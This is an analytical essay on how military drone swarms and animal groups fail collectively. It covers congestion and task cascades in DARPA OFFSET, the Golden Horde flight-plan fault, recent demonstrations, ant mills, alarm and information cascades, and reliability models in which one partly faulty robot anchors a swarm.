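The first team, CCAST, used a central computer called the dispatcher to assign tasks, and all messages passed through a mobile-phone-type base station, so its drones were not a swarm in the strict sense. But each drone planned its own route, using an algorithm with some randomness, and this was enough to produce traffic jams. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) explains how the jams formed. The drones' satellite positions could be wrong by up to 5 metres, so they needed wide safety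 margins around one another. A drone with no free route had to hover while it looked for another, which used up its battery and could put it in the way of other drones. When dozens took off together from a small launch area, they blocked one another, although none was instructed to queue.

Brown and Adams simulated these jams before the exercise, and some of the results went against intuition:

- Parking the drones closer together produced fewer blockages in the Fort Campbell simulations, but the total time lost was greater. Drones stuck near the launch area could not get far enough to cause new blockages elsewhere.
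- Launching in two waves instead of one reduced congestion, but more waves did not always help. For one set of buildings in another training town, two waves were best and any more made matters worse. For a second set in the same town, the time lost kept falling up to three waves.
- A hexagonal parking pattern saved space compared with a square one, and Brown and Adams had expected it to cause no more congestion. It caused significantly more.

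The team had to run hundreds of simulations to find out how spacing and timing affected these weakly emergent jams. The result also depended on which buildings the drones had to visit, so a launch plan that worked for one mission could work poorly for the next.

Brown and Adams then compared one real shift, on 16 November, with 20 simulated runs of its mission plan. The team deployed 74 vehicles during the shift, many of them more than once. At the start there were 31 new blockages, against an average of 38 in the simulations. The times when blockages began over the first hour matched well (a correlation of 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match). Most blockages lasted less than 30 seconds in both the real shift and the simulations. The simulations were useful for forecasting when jams would form and how long they would last, but could not be used to predict which drone would get stuck.

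The simulation matched the real flights less well around one heavily defended building. The simulated drones were repeatedly blocked there, while the real ones had no blockages because the exercise's mock defences "neutralised" them and sent them home. Brown and Adams accept the lack of an enemy in the simulator as a limit of their method. It is a serious limit for a weapon, since an enemy would be trying to disrupt the mission.

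Brown and Adams chose a shift with no network outages. Gusts of up to 29 miles per hour led to abnormal operations the following day, so the comparison does not establish how well the simulator would have done in bad weather. They also report a correlation of 0.996 for the durations of blockages, but this probably reflects mostly the large number of very short blockages in both sets of data. If so, it is weaker evidence of the simulator's accuracy than it appears.

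During the real shift, a human commander nudged drones and cancelled tasks to clear jams. The simulations did not include these orders, yet most jams still ended quickly, which suggests that many of the real ones would have cleared without help. A swarm with no operator would have to rely on jams clearing on their own.

The second team, from the US company Northrop Grumman, had one operator in charge of 174 vehicles, 84 of them in the air. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), who built the system, write in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* that it is more accurately called a multi-robot system than a swarm. Its vehicles could pass messages directly to one another over a mesh network, so they did not need a single base station, but they still relied on one piece of planning software. If that software failed or lost contact with a vehicle, nobody could give the swarm commands.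 Taranta and colleagues planned to fix this by running the software on the vehicles themselves. At an earlier exercise, the team had tried a decentralised auction, in which vehicles could take on tasks without a direct link to the command software.

Taranta and colleagues also report what they call a cascade problem. When a vehicle could not finish a task, others had to take it over or the commander had to change the plan. Most of the original failures happened because vehicles could not work out their position or navigate accurately enough. Reassigning tasks was part of the design, but it meant that one vehicle's navigation error could change another vehicle's task. Even nominally identical vehicles behaved inconsistently, which made such failures harder to foresee.

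### Golden Horde: the bombs that hit the wrong place

The Golden Horde test of December 2020 failed for a reason that had little to do with swarming, according to the US Air Force Research Laboratory's account. Verbruggen writes that the mission failed because the wrong target was bombed, which at first makes the test look like a better example of a swarm doing something unexpected with a weapon.

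The weapons were two Small Diameter Bombs with added radios, a processor for joint decisions and a seeker that could detect GPS jamming. They chose from a stored list of "plays", which are set group behaviours that the weapons can switch on or off when certain conditions occur. Mission planners had also loaded rules of engagement that ranked the possible targets. The bombs could therefore choose only from options that people had approved.

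An F-16 dropped the bombs on 15 December, according to AFRL (2021). *Golden Horde Program drops 1st Collaborative Small Diameter Bombs* (McRell, 2020) gives the date as 13 December and the place as White Sands Missile Range, New Mexico. The bombs established contact with each other and detected a GPS jammer. They checked it against their rules, determined that it was not the most important target, and together identified the two highest-ranked targets. Up to this point, the group had behaved as its designers intended.

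The decision never got from each bomb's joint-decision processor to its navigation system. Brigadier General Heather Pringle, the laboratory's commander, explained that her team had loaded a flight plan that could not accept updates from the processor, according to Defense News' *US Air Force’s ‘Golden Horde’ swarming munitions program to get second chance* (2021). Both bombs flew to a fail-safe location that people had set before the flight. The test met nine of its 13 objectives.

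This was an ordinary software fault. If the F-16 had dropped a single bomb with the same flight plan, and the bomb's processor had chosen the right target without any partner, the bomb would still have flown to the fail-safe point. The error did not depend on interaction between the bombs, and according to AFRL that interaction worked.

AFRL was explaining its own failure, so its account deserves some scepticism, but the outcome is consistent with it. If the bombs had agreed on a bad target, they should have turned towards it, but both stayed on their original course. A later test also supports the explanation. The team corrected the software, checked it in simulations that included the real hardware, and dropped four bombs on 19 February 2021. AFRL (2021) reports that these bombs divided several targets among themselves and struck them at coordinated times.

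As Verbruggen says, the bombs missed the targets they had selected. They instead hit the fallback point that people had chosen, which was the most predictable place they could have gone. This kind of failure is reassuring for anyone worried about harm, as long as the fallback location is safe.

The same ordinary fault could have caused a problem for the group if only one bomb had carried the wrong flight plan. The two bombs would have agreed on how to divide the targets, but only one would have carried out its part, and the other target would have gone unhit. Inside Defense reports that the laboratory began fixing its software processes after what it called an unforeseen error. That was sensible, because a test of the joint decision alone would have missed the error.

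The programme's last flight, on 25 May 2021, used six bombs from two aircraft. This time a ground station sent the group a new high-priority target during the flight, according to AFRL (2021), so the test included external control. The laboratory had already cancelled plans to fly the bombs with a second type of weapon, a decoy, and moved the programme towards simulation. No larger or more varied Golden Horde swarm ever flew.

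### Recent demonstrations

Demonstrations since late 2025 have involved fewer drones than Perdix or OFFSET, but several have practised complete attacks.

In December 2025 the defence software company Auterion showed government customers in Munich a group of eight first-person-view (FPV) drones and two fixed-wing drones. A pilot normally steers an FPV drone by watching its camera feed, but Auterion claims its software coordinated drones from three manufacturers from the search to a synchronised strike, while people supervised and made the decisions. McNabb (2025), in *Auterion Demonstrates First Multi-Manufacturer Combat Drone Swarm*, repeats the claim that this was a world first but gives no measurements of how much the drones adapted to one another.

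In a US military demonstration with live explosives at Camp Blanding, Florida, on 8 January 2026, one operator commanded four FPV drones, one of which led the other three towards a column of inflatable tanks. An official called this the first "kinetic" drone swarm on American soil. When DefenseScoop asked about the use of AI, the official did not say whether it had played any part (*U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm*, 2026). Three drones can follow a leader with almost no collective decision-making, so the demonstration may have involved very little.

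In 2026, soldiers from Australia, Britain and the United States, the members of the AUKUS defence pact, flew up to six drones at a time on Salisbury Plain in southern England. Earlier exercises had used two. Operators assigned areas and types of mission, and the software divided each search area (Australian Department of Defence, *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics*, 2026). It is unclear from the account whether the drones negotiated the division among themselves or one program calculated it for all of them. A swarm directed by one program would be easier to predict but would depend on that program.

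A trial near Delhi in June 2026 had the strongest claim to decentralised coordination. The companies Tashi Network and DroneVerse say that their drones exchanged tasks directly, with no central ground station. A human authorised a payload drop, and the drones arranged the details among themselves. In a separate search mission, one drone returned early with a low battery and the others divided up its sector. Aviation & Defence Universe (2026) reports these claims but gives neither the number of drones nor any results from repeated trials. If the account is accurate, the designers intended this redistribution, since they built the system to cover for missing drones.

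The uncertainty is greatest for the demonstration at Grafenwöhr, Germany, on 12 November 2026. A robotic ground vehicle drove out of a shipping container and launched 18 drones at a target on the range. *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany* (Singsit, 2026) describes coordinated drone strikes. But the Ukrainian technology site GSMinfo (2026) points out that the Army has not explained whether the drones interacted or only carried out prepared tasks. If the tasks were prepared, the attack was closer to a drone light show than to a self-coordinating swarm.

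### Reports from combat

Combat reports are ambiguous in the same way. During the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan, journalists and analysts frequently wrote about drone swarms over Nagorno-Karabakh, but Verbruggen counts such formations as proto-swarms at best.

Israel reportedly used a swarm against Hamas in Gaza in 2021. Hälterlein dates the first combat use of a swarm to the same year. DefenseScoop calls Israel's the first known authentic swarm but does not say how many drones it had, how they communicated or what their operators decided, so it is unclear from that report whether the drones made any decisions as a group.

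In September 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Ukrainian forces were using software from the company Swarmer, typically with groups of three drones that determined among themselves when each would strike. This would count as small-scale coordination. GSMinfo adds that the war in Ukraine has shown how much drones depend on good links, navigation and resistance to jamming, so success on a test range does not mean that a system is ready for combat.

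### How much unplanned behaviour there has been

The table compares the military demonstrations. "None reported" means only that the account mentions no failure.

| Flight | Drones | Coordination and links | Human decisions | Failures | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval Postgraduate School, 2015 | 50 | Followers and leaders; wireless | Two operators managed behaviour and condition | None reported | U.S. Navy |
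| Perdix, 2016 | 103 | No leader, every drone in contact with every other (developer's claim) | Not stated | None reported | Department of Defense |
| CODE, 2018 | Up to 6 real, 24 simulated | Joint planning over limited links | Objectives, before the link failed | None reported | DARPA |
| Golden Horde, December 2020 | 2 bombs | Joint choice from stored plays; radio | Target priorities, plays and fail-safe point | Navigation never received the chosen targets | AFRL |
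| OFFSET, CCAST team, 2021 | 74, air and ground | Central dispatcher, own route planning; base station | One commander started plans and cleared jams | Congestion | Brown and Adams |
| OFFSET, Northrop team, 2021 | 174, air and ground | Central planning software; mesh network | One operator gave group commands | Navigation errors, collisions, tasks passed to other vehicles | Taranta and colleagues |
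| Munich, 2025 | 10 | Auterion's software (developer's claim); link between drones not stated | Supervision and decisions | None reported | McNabb |
| Camp Blanding, 2026 | 4 | One leader, three followers; common communication system | One operator commanded the group | None reported | DefenseScoop |
| Salisbury Plain, 2026 | Up to 6 | Software divided the area; link between drones not stated | Areas and types of mission | None reported | Australian Department of Defence |
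| Near Delhi, 2026 | Not stated | Direct exchange over a mesh (developers' claim) | Authorised the payload drop | One low battery; others took over the sector | Aviation & Defence Universe |
| Grafenwöhr, 2026 | 18 | Not explained | Not stated | None reported | GSMinfo |

The clear evidence of unplanned group behaviour comes from OFFSET, in the jams that CCAST measured and, less clearly, in the knock-on effects of failed tasks in the Northrop team's vehicles. Both are closer to road traffic, where drivers following sensible rules still get in one another's way, than to a swarm forming a surprising plan of its own. The public accounts contain no well-documented case in which drones' interactions led them to attack something that their designers or operators had not intended.

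Good design may partly explain this. Golden Horde's list of approved plays limited which actions the bombs could take, and its fail-safe point limited where they could go when something went wrong. CCAST's simulations helped its team prepare for congestion. But the flights give little reason to credit design with more than that, because most of them did not test the group severely.

Small numbers and simple missions better explain the results of the recent flights. Among four drones, only six pairs can interact, compared with 5,253 among 103. Following a leader or dividing a field into strips also gives the drones few chances to interact in unexpected ways. Larger outdoor tests are expensive and awkward to arrange. *Designing, Deployment and Field Testing of C2Stack for Networked Intelligent Software-Defined UAVs* (2026) reports that only two of the team's drones could fly safely inside a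 netted enclosure. Flying nine required a large open site, licences for every aircraft and several days of travel with the equipment. Nathan Ecelbarger, whose association helped to run the Camp Blanding demonstration, told DefenseScoop that red tape prevents such tests at many US bases.

Small numbers cannot explain the clean record of Perdix, however. A more likely explanation is that the public has seen only an announcement of success. Most of the accounts in the table come from the developers or the armed forces that ran the swarms, and they had no obvious reason to describe odd formations or drones that wandered off. A failure was reported for Golden Horde, but two bombs that miss their selected targets are hard to present as a complete success. The two OFFSET teams described their work at length for other engineers, and both reported group-level problems. This is a small sample, but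 it suggests that fuller accounts of other large flights would include more such problems.

The flight record is therefore poor evidence of whether large swarms behave as planned or tend to behave erratically. Logs from repeated flights of the same mission would be far more useful than another flight with a record number of drones, especially if the operator sent no commands and the developers published the bad runs along with the good ones.

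## Collective failures in animal groups

Published accounts of drone flights contain little about failures, but biologists have described failures in animal groups for about a century. In ant mills, false alarms and information cascades, each animal follows a rule that usually serves it well, yet the group does something useless or dangerous. A drone swarm can fail in the same way only if it shares the feature that causes the failure, and engineers can sometimes remove that feature from the design.

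### Ant mills

Army ants are blind and find their way by following the pheromone trails that other ants leave. According to Delsuc (2003), in *Army Ants Trapped by Their Evolutionary History*, a mill, which is a ring of ants with no leader, starts with a disturbance that cuts a group of foragers off from the main column. The stray ants follow the ants in front of them. If the front of their column meets its own tail, the leading ants start following the ants at the back, and the column becomes a ring.

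The American naturalist William Beebe found an ant mill 365 metres in circumference in the jungle of British Guiana. The column was six ants wide in many places, and most of the ants were carrying eggs or larvae as if moving to a new nest, according to the passage quoted in Futility Closet's *Round and Round* (2015). Schneirla analysed another mill in the open in *A unique case of circular milling in ants* (1944), and compared it with a laboratory case and with the mills of schooling fish.

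The ants' scent trail keeps the ring going. *Ants Can Learn to Forage on One-Way Trails* explains that trail pheromone constantly evaporates, so a trail's strength depends on how many ants are using it. This normally helps the colony, because the shorter of two routes attracts more ants and the longer one fades. In a mill, however, the marching ants keep refreshing the loop, and any way out starts with little or no scent.

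Animals that follow trails can escape a mill, although Delsuc calls mills fatal and Futility Closet says that the ants march until they die of exhaustion because nothing can break the cycle. *Plasticity of collective behavior in a nomadic early spring folivore* retells how the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre watched a colony of pine processionary caterpillars circle the rim of a flower pot, with food nearby. On the third morning, the lead caterpillar strayed into the pot and six others followed, but they found nothing and returned to the rim. On the eighth day, a caterpillar stuck behind a motionless one left the trail and went down the outside of the pot. The caterpillars behind it followed, and the group soon reached a pine branch at the base. Fabre concluded that cold, weakness and hunger had to disorganise the procession before it could escape.

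A mill forms when animals' movements create a closed feedback loop, in which each animal guides the next and the last guides the first. A drone swarm has the same loop if its drones follow one another by camera and lose their leader. The swarm does not need a scent trail to form a mill, since the simulated animals of Couzin and colleagues formed rings without one.

Drones can detect such a loop in ways that ants cannot. Suppose 20 drones fly in a column. The leader broadcasts the number 0, and every other drone broadcasts one more than the number it receives from the drone in front, so the last drone broadcasts 19. If the column closes into a ring, no drone broadcasts 0 any more and the numbers keep rising, so any number above 19 reveals the loop. Drones without radio could use their gyroscopes instead, because a drone turns through 360 degrees on every lap.

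A drone that has detected the loop still needs somewhere to go, as the caterpillars' failed escape on the third morning illustrates. A fallback location that people chose before launch would be enough. The software would also need to determine whether the drones were circling for a good reason, such as watching a building. Mills may serve a purpose in animals too. *Plant–animal worms round themselves up in circular mills on the beach* suggests that marine worms may use them to draw in other worms and form the dense films in which they catch sunlight.

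If unarmed drones formed a mill and no one detected it, they would circle until their batteries ran low. This would mostly harm the mission. An observer could predict their paths more accurately than in normal flight.

### False alarms

When one animal flees, its neighbours may flee too without seeing any danger themselves. This saves lives if the first animal has spotted a predator, but the same sensitivity can make the whole group flee from a false alarm.

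How far an alarm spreads depends on how many reacting neighbours it takes to set off the next animal. In a simple contagion one is enough, while a complex contagion needs several. Rosenthal and colleagues (2015) studied alarm cascades in golden shiners, a small schooling fish. According to *Transition from simple to complex contagion in collective decision-making*, they modelled each fish as reacting once a certain fraction of its neighbours had reacted. They suspected a complex contagion because the interaction network was highly clustered, meaning that a fish's neighbours were often neighbours of one another. Clustering helps a complex contagion spread because two fish that react side by side are likely to share several neighbours, each of which then sees two fish reacting.

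According to the paper, a shiner chooses from a continuous range of responses, but a threshold model only lets it react or not react. This limitation matters less for drones, because an engineer may well program an alarm as a yes or no.

False alarms could spread through a swarm less often if each drone fled only when a threshold number of its neighbours were alarmed. Suppose 100 drones fly in a grid where each has up to six neighbours, and each has an independent 1% chance of raising a false alarm in any minute. If one alarmed neighbour is enough to make a drone flee, the whole swarm will flee in about 63% of minutes. If it takes two, a false alarm can spread only when two drones that share a neighbour raise one in the same minute, and the chance of that is below 9%. However, a drone that alone sees a real danger can then no longer warn the others.

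The calculation also depends on the errors being independent. If low sun dazzles thirty cameras at once, a threshold of two gives almost no protection. Engineers can have the drones check an alarm against a different kind of sensor, but a swarm avoiding a collision may not have time for that.

Testers also have to establish that an alarm passed from one member to another. When a wave of movement crosses a school of fish, the fish may be copying each other, or the ones further back may have seen the predator later. *Flash Expansion Threshold in Whirligig Swarms* describes an experiment that separates these explanations. The researchers mixed sighted and unsighted whirligig beetles in different proportions and simulated an attack from the air. The unsighted beetles could not see the attack, so any that reacted were responding to other beetles. Drone testers could do the same by switching off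 the threat sensors on most of a swarm and triggering those on the rest.

High sensitivity to neighbours causes false alarms in animal groups, and drones have the same sensitivity whenever their rules let one drone's warning trigger another's. The harm depends on how the drones respond. Drones that scatter may collide or lose contact with one another, but a swarm that attacks in response is far more dangerous.

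### Information cascades

In an information cascade, individuals copy earlier choices even when their own evidence points the other way. *Agenda Setting and The Emperor’s New Clothes* gives an example with people. Alice's evidence favours one burger restaurant, but Bob and Carol have chosen another. If she assumes that each of them chose on evidence as good as hers, the evidence is two to one against her restaurant, and she sensibly joins them. The next person sees three people at the same restaurant, although Alice's choice added no evidence about the food.

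Suppose that 100 drones are looking for a lost hiker's radio beacon, which is in either the north or the south valley. Each drone's own reading is right 70% of the time. The drones announce a choice one after another, and each goes by the balance of earlier choices and its own reading, trusting its own reading in a tie. The first two both choose correctly with a probability of 49% and both choose wrongly with a probability of 9%. In either case, all the others follow. If the first two disagree, their choices cancel out and the next two are in the same position as the first two were. The chance that the swarm ends up in the wrong valley is therefore

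$$\frac{0.09}{0.49 + 0.09} \approx 0.16$$

A simple majority of all 100 readings would be wrong less than once in 10,000 trials. The drones have collected enough information to find the right valley, but most of it never reaches the group because they broadcast their choices instead of their readings. Adding another 900 drones would not help, since they would copy as well.

Whether animals often fall into this trap is less clear than the arithmetic. According to *When to use social information*, animals weigh what others do against what they have learned themselves, based on how reliable each is, rather than copying indiscriminately. *Social information use increases with decreasing winter temperature in a passerine bird* reports that wild black-capped chickadees relied more on one another as the weather got colder and less as it got milder. The researchers had predicted this because searching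 alone takes more energy in the cold.

*Conditional Use of Social and Private Information Guides House-Hunting Ants* argues that ants looking for a nest have good reasons to copy their nestmates by following a trail. The nestmates share their interests, the trail fades when it is out of date, and ants lay stronger trails to better sites. The existence of a trail therefore implies that some ant has made a good choice. But that inference fails in an ant mill, where the trail is fresh but leads nowhere, and in a cascade, where most of the apparent support comes from copying.

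A drone swarm may be prone to similar failures if its drones copy one another without independent checks. The averaging rule for consensus avoids this as long as each drone takes its measurement before it receives data from the others, because every drone's starting value counts equally in the result. Auctions and sequential votes need more care. Pooling measurements can still fail when the drones share the same flaw. If all 100 drones run the same image-recognition software and it mistakes a bus for a military truck, they may all make that mistake, and a majority vote will confirm it. For an armed swarm this could be worse than a mill or a scattering, because the drones would agree on the wrong target and carry out a coordinated attack on it.

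### A dispute about marching locusts

Engineers who borrow rules from animals also have to ask whether biologists have identified the right ones. The Vicsek model predicts that a group will become ordered as its density rises, and laboratory experiments on young desert locusts by Buhl and colleagues (2006) seemed to confirm this. *The behavioral mechanisms governing collective motion in swarming locusts* (Sayin, Couzin-Fuchs and colleagues, 2025) disputes both the prediction and the alignment rule behind it. The models it rejects for locusts include an earlier one by its senior author, Iain Couzin.

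In Kenya in 2020, researchers caught young, flightless locusts from marching bands, blocked one of their senses and put them back. Locusts that could not smell still marched with the band, but fully blinded ones moved in random directions, even in dense columns where other locusts kept touching them. The locusts therefore needed vision to march together, but the experiment did not show how they used what they saw.

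Density and alignment usually rise together in a real swarm, so it is hard to tell which a locust responds to. Sayin and colleagues separated them by letting real locusts walk freely among virtual ones. They independently varied the density, from 1 to 64 locusts per square metre, and the alignment of the virtual locusts. In 421 trials, the real locusts followed well-aligned swarms much more closely than disordered ones, while density made no significant difference. When the researchers reanalysed Buhl and colleagues' data and allowed for the statistical effects of group size, they found no effect of density there either.

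These results do not rule out an alignment rule, since an animal that copies its neighbours' headings would also do better in an orderly crowd. The more telling experiment placed a locust midway between two bands marching in the same direction. If locusts followed an alignment rule, it would march alongside them, because the attractions to the left and right would cancel out. The 50 locusts tested mostly headed straight for one band or the other, across the direction of the march.

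Sayin and colleagues propose that the locust's brain represents the direction of each neighbour, and that these directions compete until one wins. When two virtual locusts marched close together, a real locust walked between them, but beyond a certain separation it followed one of them. Simulated groups that used this mechanism marched in a common direction without any alignment rule.

The evidence against explicit alignment in these locusts is strong, but the evidence for the proposed mechanism is weaker. Locusts behave as the model predicts, yet nobody has described the brain circuits that would carry out this mechanism. The virtual neighbours also marched at constant velocity, so they could not respond as real ones would, although film of 2,000 real locusts in an arena showed similar close pursuit. The experiments provide no direct evidence about birds or fish. Wright (2025) quotes Christina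 Kurzthaler, a physicist from outside the team, who considers it promising to add decision-making to such models.

This doesn't invalidate the Vicsek model as mathematics, and a drone programmed to align with its neighbours will still do so. But designers can no longer cite locusts as evidence that the rule works in huge natural swarms. The University of Konstanz's *Scientists rewrite the rules of swarming locusts* suggests that swarm robotics might benefit from the locusts' strategies. This is untested, and the strategy could cause problems in the air because a drone midway between two subgroups might turn sideways into one of them.

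As with the six circling dots, more than one mechanism could explain the locusts' orderly march, and the difference between them became obvious only when a locust stood between two bands. Similarly, a simulator that reproduces a drone swarm's ordinary flights may contain the wrong rules and give incorrect predictions when the swarm splits in two.

### How far the analogy goes

Army ants still form mills, although they have had a very long time to lose the habit. Their defining traits include group hunting, frequent nest moves and wingless queens. Borowiec (2019), in *Convergent evolution of the army ant syndrome and congruence in big-data phylogenetics*, describes these traits as a case of long-term evolutionary stasis, meaning that they have changed little. A likely reason why mills persist is that natural selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants overall, so following a trail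 can benefit the species even if it occasionally kills a group of foragers.

A commander with a single swarm over a town cannot accept failures on those terms, so nature's having tested a rule is a poor reason to think it safe, even when biologists have described the rule correctly. However, the persistence of ant mills does not mean that drone swarms must fail in the same way. Selection can only act on the variation that ants happen to have, while an engineer who has seen one mill can add a timer, a memory of places visited or a check on which drone is leading, and install it on every drone the next day.

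Each added safeguard creates new interactions that also need testing. If every drone in a ring has the same timer, they may all leave at the same moment and get in one another's way, like the CCAST drones that took off together. Randomly varying the timers would help, by deliberately creating the kind of differences that cold and hunger created among Fabre's caterpillars. Some of the best safeguards, such as passing numbers down a column or pooling readings, also require drones to exchange messages. A swarm that has lost its radio and follows by camera alone cannot use them, so it most resembles a column of ants.

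## How one faulty drone can hold back the whole swarm

Engineers often call swarms robust because no single member is essential. *Past, Present, and Future of Swarm Robotics* (2021), a review of the field, states that losing some robots should not affect overall performance, because others can take over their work.

Experiments support this for robots that drop out. In *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* (2024), a group of real robots, some of them flying, reorganised and continued its mission after several had failed permanently. In simulated foraging, Jin and colleagues found that the remaining robots adjusted their paths and kept transport orderly and flowing, but the researchers caution that these tests do not provide a worst-case guarantee.

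But a robot can also partly fail and keep influencing its neighbours. In that case, a larger swarm may be less reliable than a smaller one.

### Which faults matter

In *Safety in Numbers*, Winfield and Nembrini (2005) examined the possible faults in a group of wheeled robots that stay together by radio. Each robot regularly broadcasts its identity and a list of its neighbours. If a robot loses contact with a neighbour, and few of its other neighbours are still in touch with the lost one, it treats this as a sign that it is leaving the group and turns round. Robots that can see a beacon turn round after any lost contact. This small difference moves the whole group towards the beacon, which it then surrounds.

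Winfield and Nembrini considered six faults a robot could have: faults in its motors, radio, collision sensors, beacon sensor or control software, and total failure. They judged how each would affect five group behaviours, such as staying together and moving to the beacon. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect, nine had a minor effect and six were serious. All six serious cases involved a robot that could no longer travel but still had a working radio. Its neighbours treat it as a normal member and turn back when they lose contact with it, so it anchors the group.

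A robot that loses all power is much less of a problem, because the others treat it as an obstacle and go round it. Winfield and Nembrini rated this the least serious of the six faults. They also rated a broken radio as minor, since the robot wanders off and the group carries on without it. That rating considers only the effect on the group's pattern, and an armed drone that has wandered off may be the most dangerous member of its swarm.

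They then wrote a simple formula for the reliability $R$ of a group of $N$ robots:

$$R = (1-p_1)^N - p_6^N$$

Here $p_1$ is the chance that a given robot becomes an anchor, and $p_6$ is the chance that it fails completely. The group fails if any robot becomes an anchor or if every robot fails completely. With $p_1 = 0.001$ and $p_6 = 0.1$, a group of three robots is 99.6% reliable, while a group of 100 is only about 90.5% reliable. Adding robots soon stops helping because the chance of losing all of them is already tiny and each new robot could become an anchor.

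Winfield and Nembrini attach a "health warning" to this result because three robots are too few to produce the group behaviour, and their simulations suggested that a group can sometimes pull free of an anchor. They still concluded that swarms deserve to be called robust, but Winfield's next study of the problem, with Jan Dyre Bjerknes, was less favourable.

### Pulling free of an anchor

Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, measured how long a group takes to escape. They used ten e-pucks, the same type of small wheeled robot that Jin and colleagues used. Each robot flashes an infrared light and avoids others that come too close. If it has not had to avoid another robot for 2.5 seconds, it uses the flashes around it to estimate the centre of the group and turns towards it.

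Each robot's sensor registers only whether the beacon's light reaches it or another robot is in the way, so no robot can detect the beacon's direction. Robots in the light keep slightly further from their neighbours than robots in shadow, which is enough to move the group towards the beacon at about 12 centimetres a minute. The movement is weakly emergent and needs at least five robots.

Bjerknes and Winfield switched off one or two robots completely, or disabled only their motors, and timed how long the last escaping robot took to get clear. They ran each case ten times.

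| Failure | Average time to get clear |
|---|---|
| None (time to move the same distance) | 328 seconds |
| One robot, completely dead | 387 seconds |
| Two robots, completely dead | 453 seconds |
| One robot, motors only | 879 seconds |
| Two robots, motors only | 1,279 seconds, in the six runs that succeeded |

The extra minute for one dead robot is well within the variation between runs, so it may not be a real delay. The delay for one robot with dead motors is far too large for that variation to explain. That robot keeps flashing, and its neighbours include it when they estimate where the group is. In one run, a healthy robot stayed in orbit around the failed one after the rest had left. When two robots lost their motors, the group broke down completely in four of ten runs, and in the others up to three healthy robots stayed behind.

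### Why a larger group did worse

To estimate what would happen in larger groups, Bjerknes and Winfield used a standard model for systems that work as long as at least $k$ of their $N$ parts do:

$$R = \sum_{i=k}^{N} \binom{N}{i}\, q^{\,i} (1-q)^{N-i}, \qquad q = e^{-t/T}$$

The chance that one robot is still working after time $t$ is $q$, and $T$ is the average time before a robot fails. The value used for $T$, eight hours, comes from a study that tracked 13 robots over two years. The assumption that a group can tolerate failures in 10% of its members is based on the group of ten, which always escaped from one anchor but often failed to escape from two.

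The time $t$ is how long the group needs to get clear of an anchor, and it grows with the group. Four times as many robots form a group twice as wide, which also moves at half the speed, so it takes four times as long to pass a failed member. Ten robots took 879 seconds, or about 88 seconds per robot. The formula then gives these results:

| Robots | Time to get clear | Expected failures in that time | Failures tolerated | Reliability |
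|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 minutes | 0.3 | 1 | 97% |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 1.2 | 2 | 89% |
| 40 | 59 minutes | 4.6 | 4 | 51% |
| 100 | 147 minutes | 26 | 10 | Below 0.1% |

Doubling the size of the group doubles the number of failures it can tolerate but nearly quadruples the number to expect, because twice as many robots are at risk for twice as long. With better robots, the problem still arises, but in larger groups. If $T$ is 24 hours instead of eight, the group can have about 70 robots, rather than about 20, before its reliability falls to 90%.

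The model's figures are rough. It treats every breakdown as the worst kind, which is too pessimistic, but it also uses the time needed to escape from a single anchor, which may be too optimistic because a large group can have several at once. Bjerknes and Winfield acknowledge that their evidence for the 10% tolerance comes only from groups of ten. Their stronger point is that one counterexample is enough to refute the general claim that swarms are robust.

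Some swarms may not have this weakness. *Evolution of Collective Behaviors for a Real Swarm of Aquatic Surface Robots* (2015) describes outdoor trials in which motors sometimes cut out, making a robot stop or go round in circles, but this did not compromise the swarm's overall performance. However, those faults were temporary, so no robot stayed in place permanently and held the others back.

### When size helps and when it hurts

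If any partial fault stalls the group, adding drones makes a stall more likely. Suppose that each drone has a 99% chance of completing a mission without a partial fault, and that faults are independent. The chance that ten drones all finish without one is $0.99^{10}$, or about 90%. For 100 drones, the chance is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. To get back to 90% with 100 drones, the designer would have to make each drone about ten times less likely to develop a fault.

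Now suppose that faulty drones drop out without hindering the others, and the task needs only 80 of the 100. Even if each drone has only a 90% chance of finishing, at least 80 will finish about 99.9% of the time. A group of ten that needs eight would succeed only 93% of the time, so the larger group is safer in this case.

Both calculations can use identical drones. A larger swarm is more likely to finish if faulty drones leave the group, but less likely if they stay and influence the others. Many real swarms will fall between these two cases. If the group of 100 could stop half of its partial faults from affecting the other drones, for example, its chance of finishing would rise from 37% to about 61%.

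*Swarm Performance Indicators* (2023) proposes testing whether a faulty member holds back the rest of a swarm by running the swarm with that member and then again without it. In its example, 25 simulated robots collect and deliver items. The swarm counted as fault tolerant with up to three robots that could not communicate, but not with even one that could not deliver. A robot that cannot deliver probably does more damage because it can still pick up items that others would have delivered.

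### What an anchor would look like in the air

A quadcopter that loses its motors falls instead of staying in place as a wheeled robot would, so anchors in a drone swarm are more likely to be drones that can still fly but cannot keep up. The cause may be a worn motor, a weak battery or frozen navigation software that leaves the drone hovering. The Golden Horde bombs had a broadly similar partial fault, since their radios worked and they made joint decisions, but their navigation did not act on them.

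The consensus rule shows how far such a fault can spread. Take the three drones that were agreeing on a height, starting from 90, 100 and 116 metres. Suppose that the lowest has a weak motor and cannot climb above 90 metres, but truthfully broadcasts its height. The other two keep moving towards their neighbours' values, and the only height at which they stop is 90 metres, instead of the 102 metres that all three should have reached. With 99 healthy drones the result would be the same, though it would take longer. (A drone that broadcasts false values on purpose can do more, because it can choose where the others go.)

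A designer who knows the rule can therefore predict fairly well that the group will gather around the faulty drone or settle on its value. Predicting which drone will fail, and where, is much harder. For an unarmed search swarm, the harm is mostly wasted battery. A swarm that stalls over a defended area is an easy target, and one that descends to the height of its weakest member may hit trees or power lines.

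### Finding the faulty member

Bjerknes and Winfield concluded that large swarms need something like an immune system, in which members detect faulty neighbours and limit their influence. Detection is difficult because a faulty robot that holds back the swarm looks healthy in many respects. In *From Fireflies to Fault Tolerant Swarms of Robots*, from the IRIDIA laboratory in Brussels, robots flash in synchrony, so one that stops flashing stands out. But a robot that has lost only its motors would keep flashing and pass this test.

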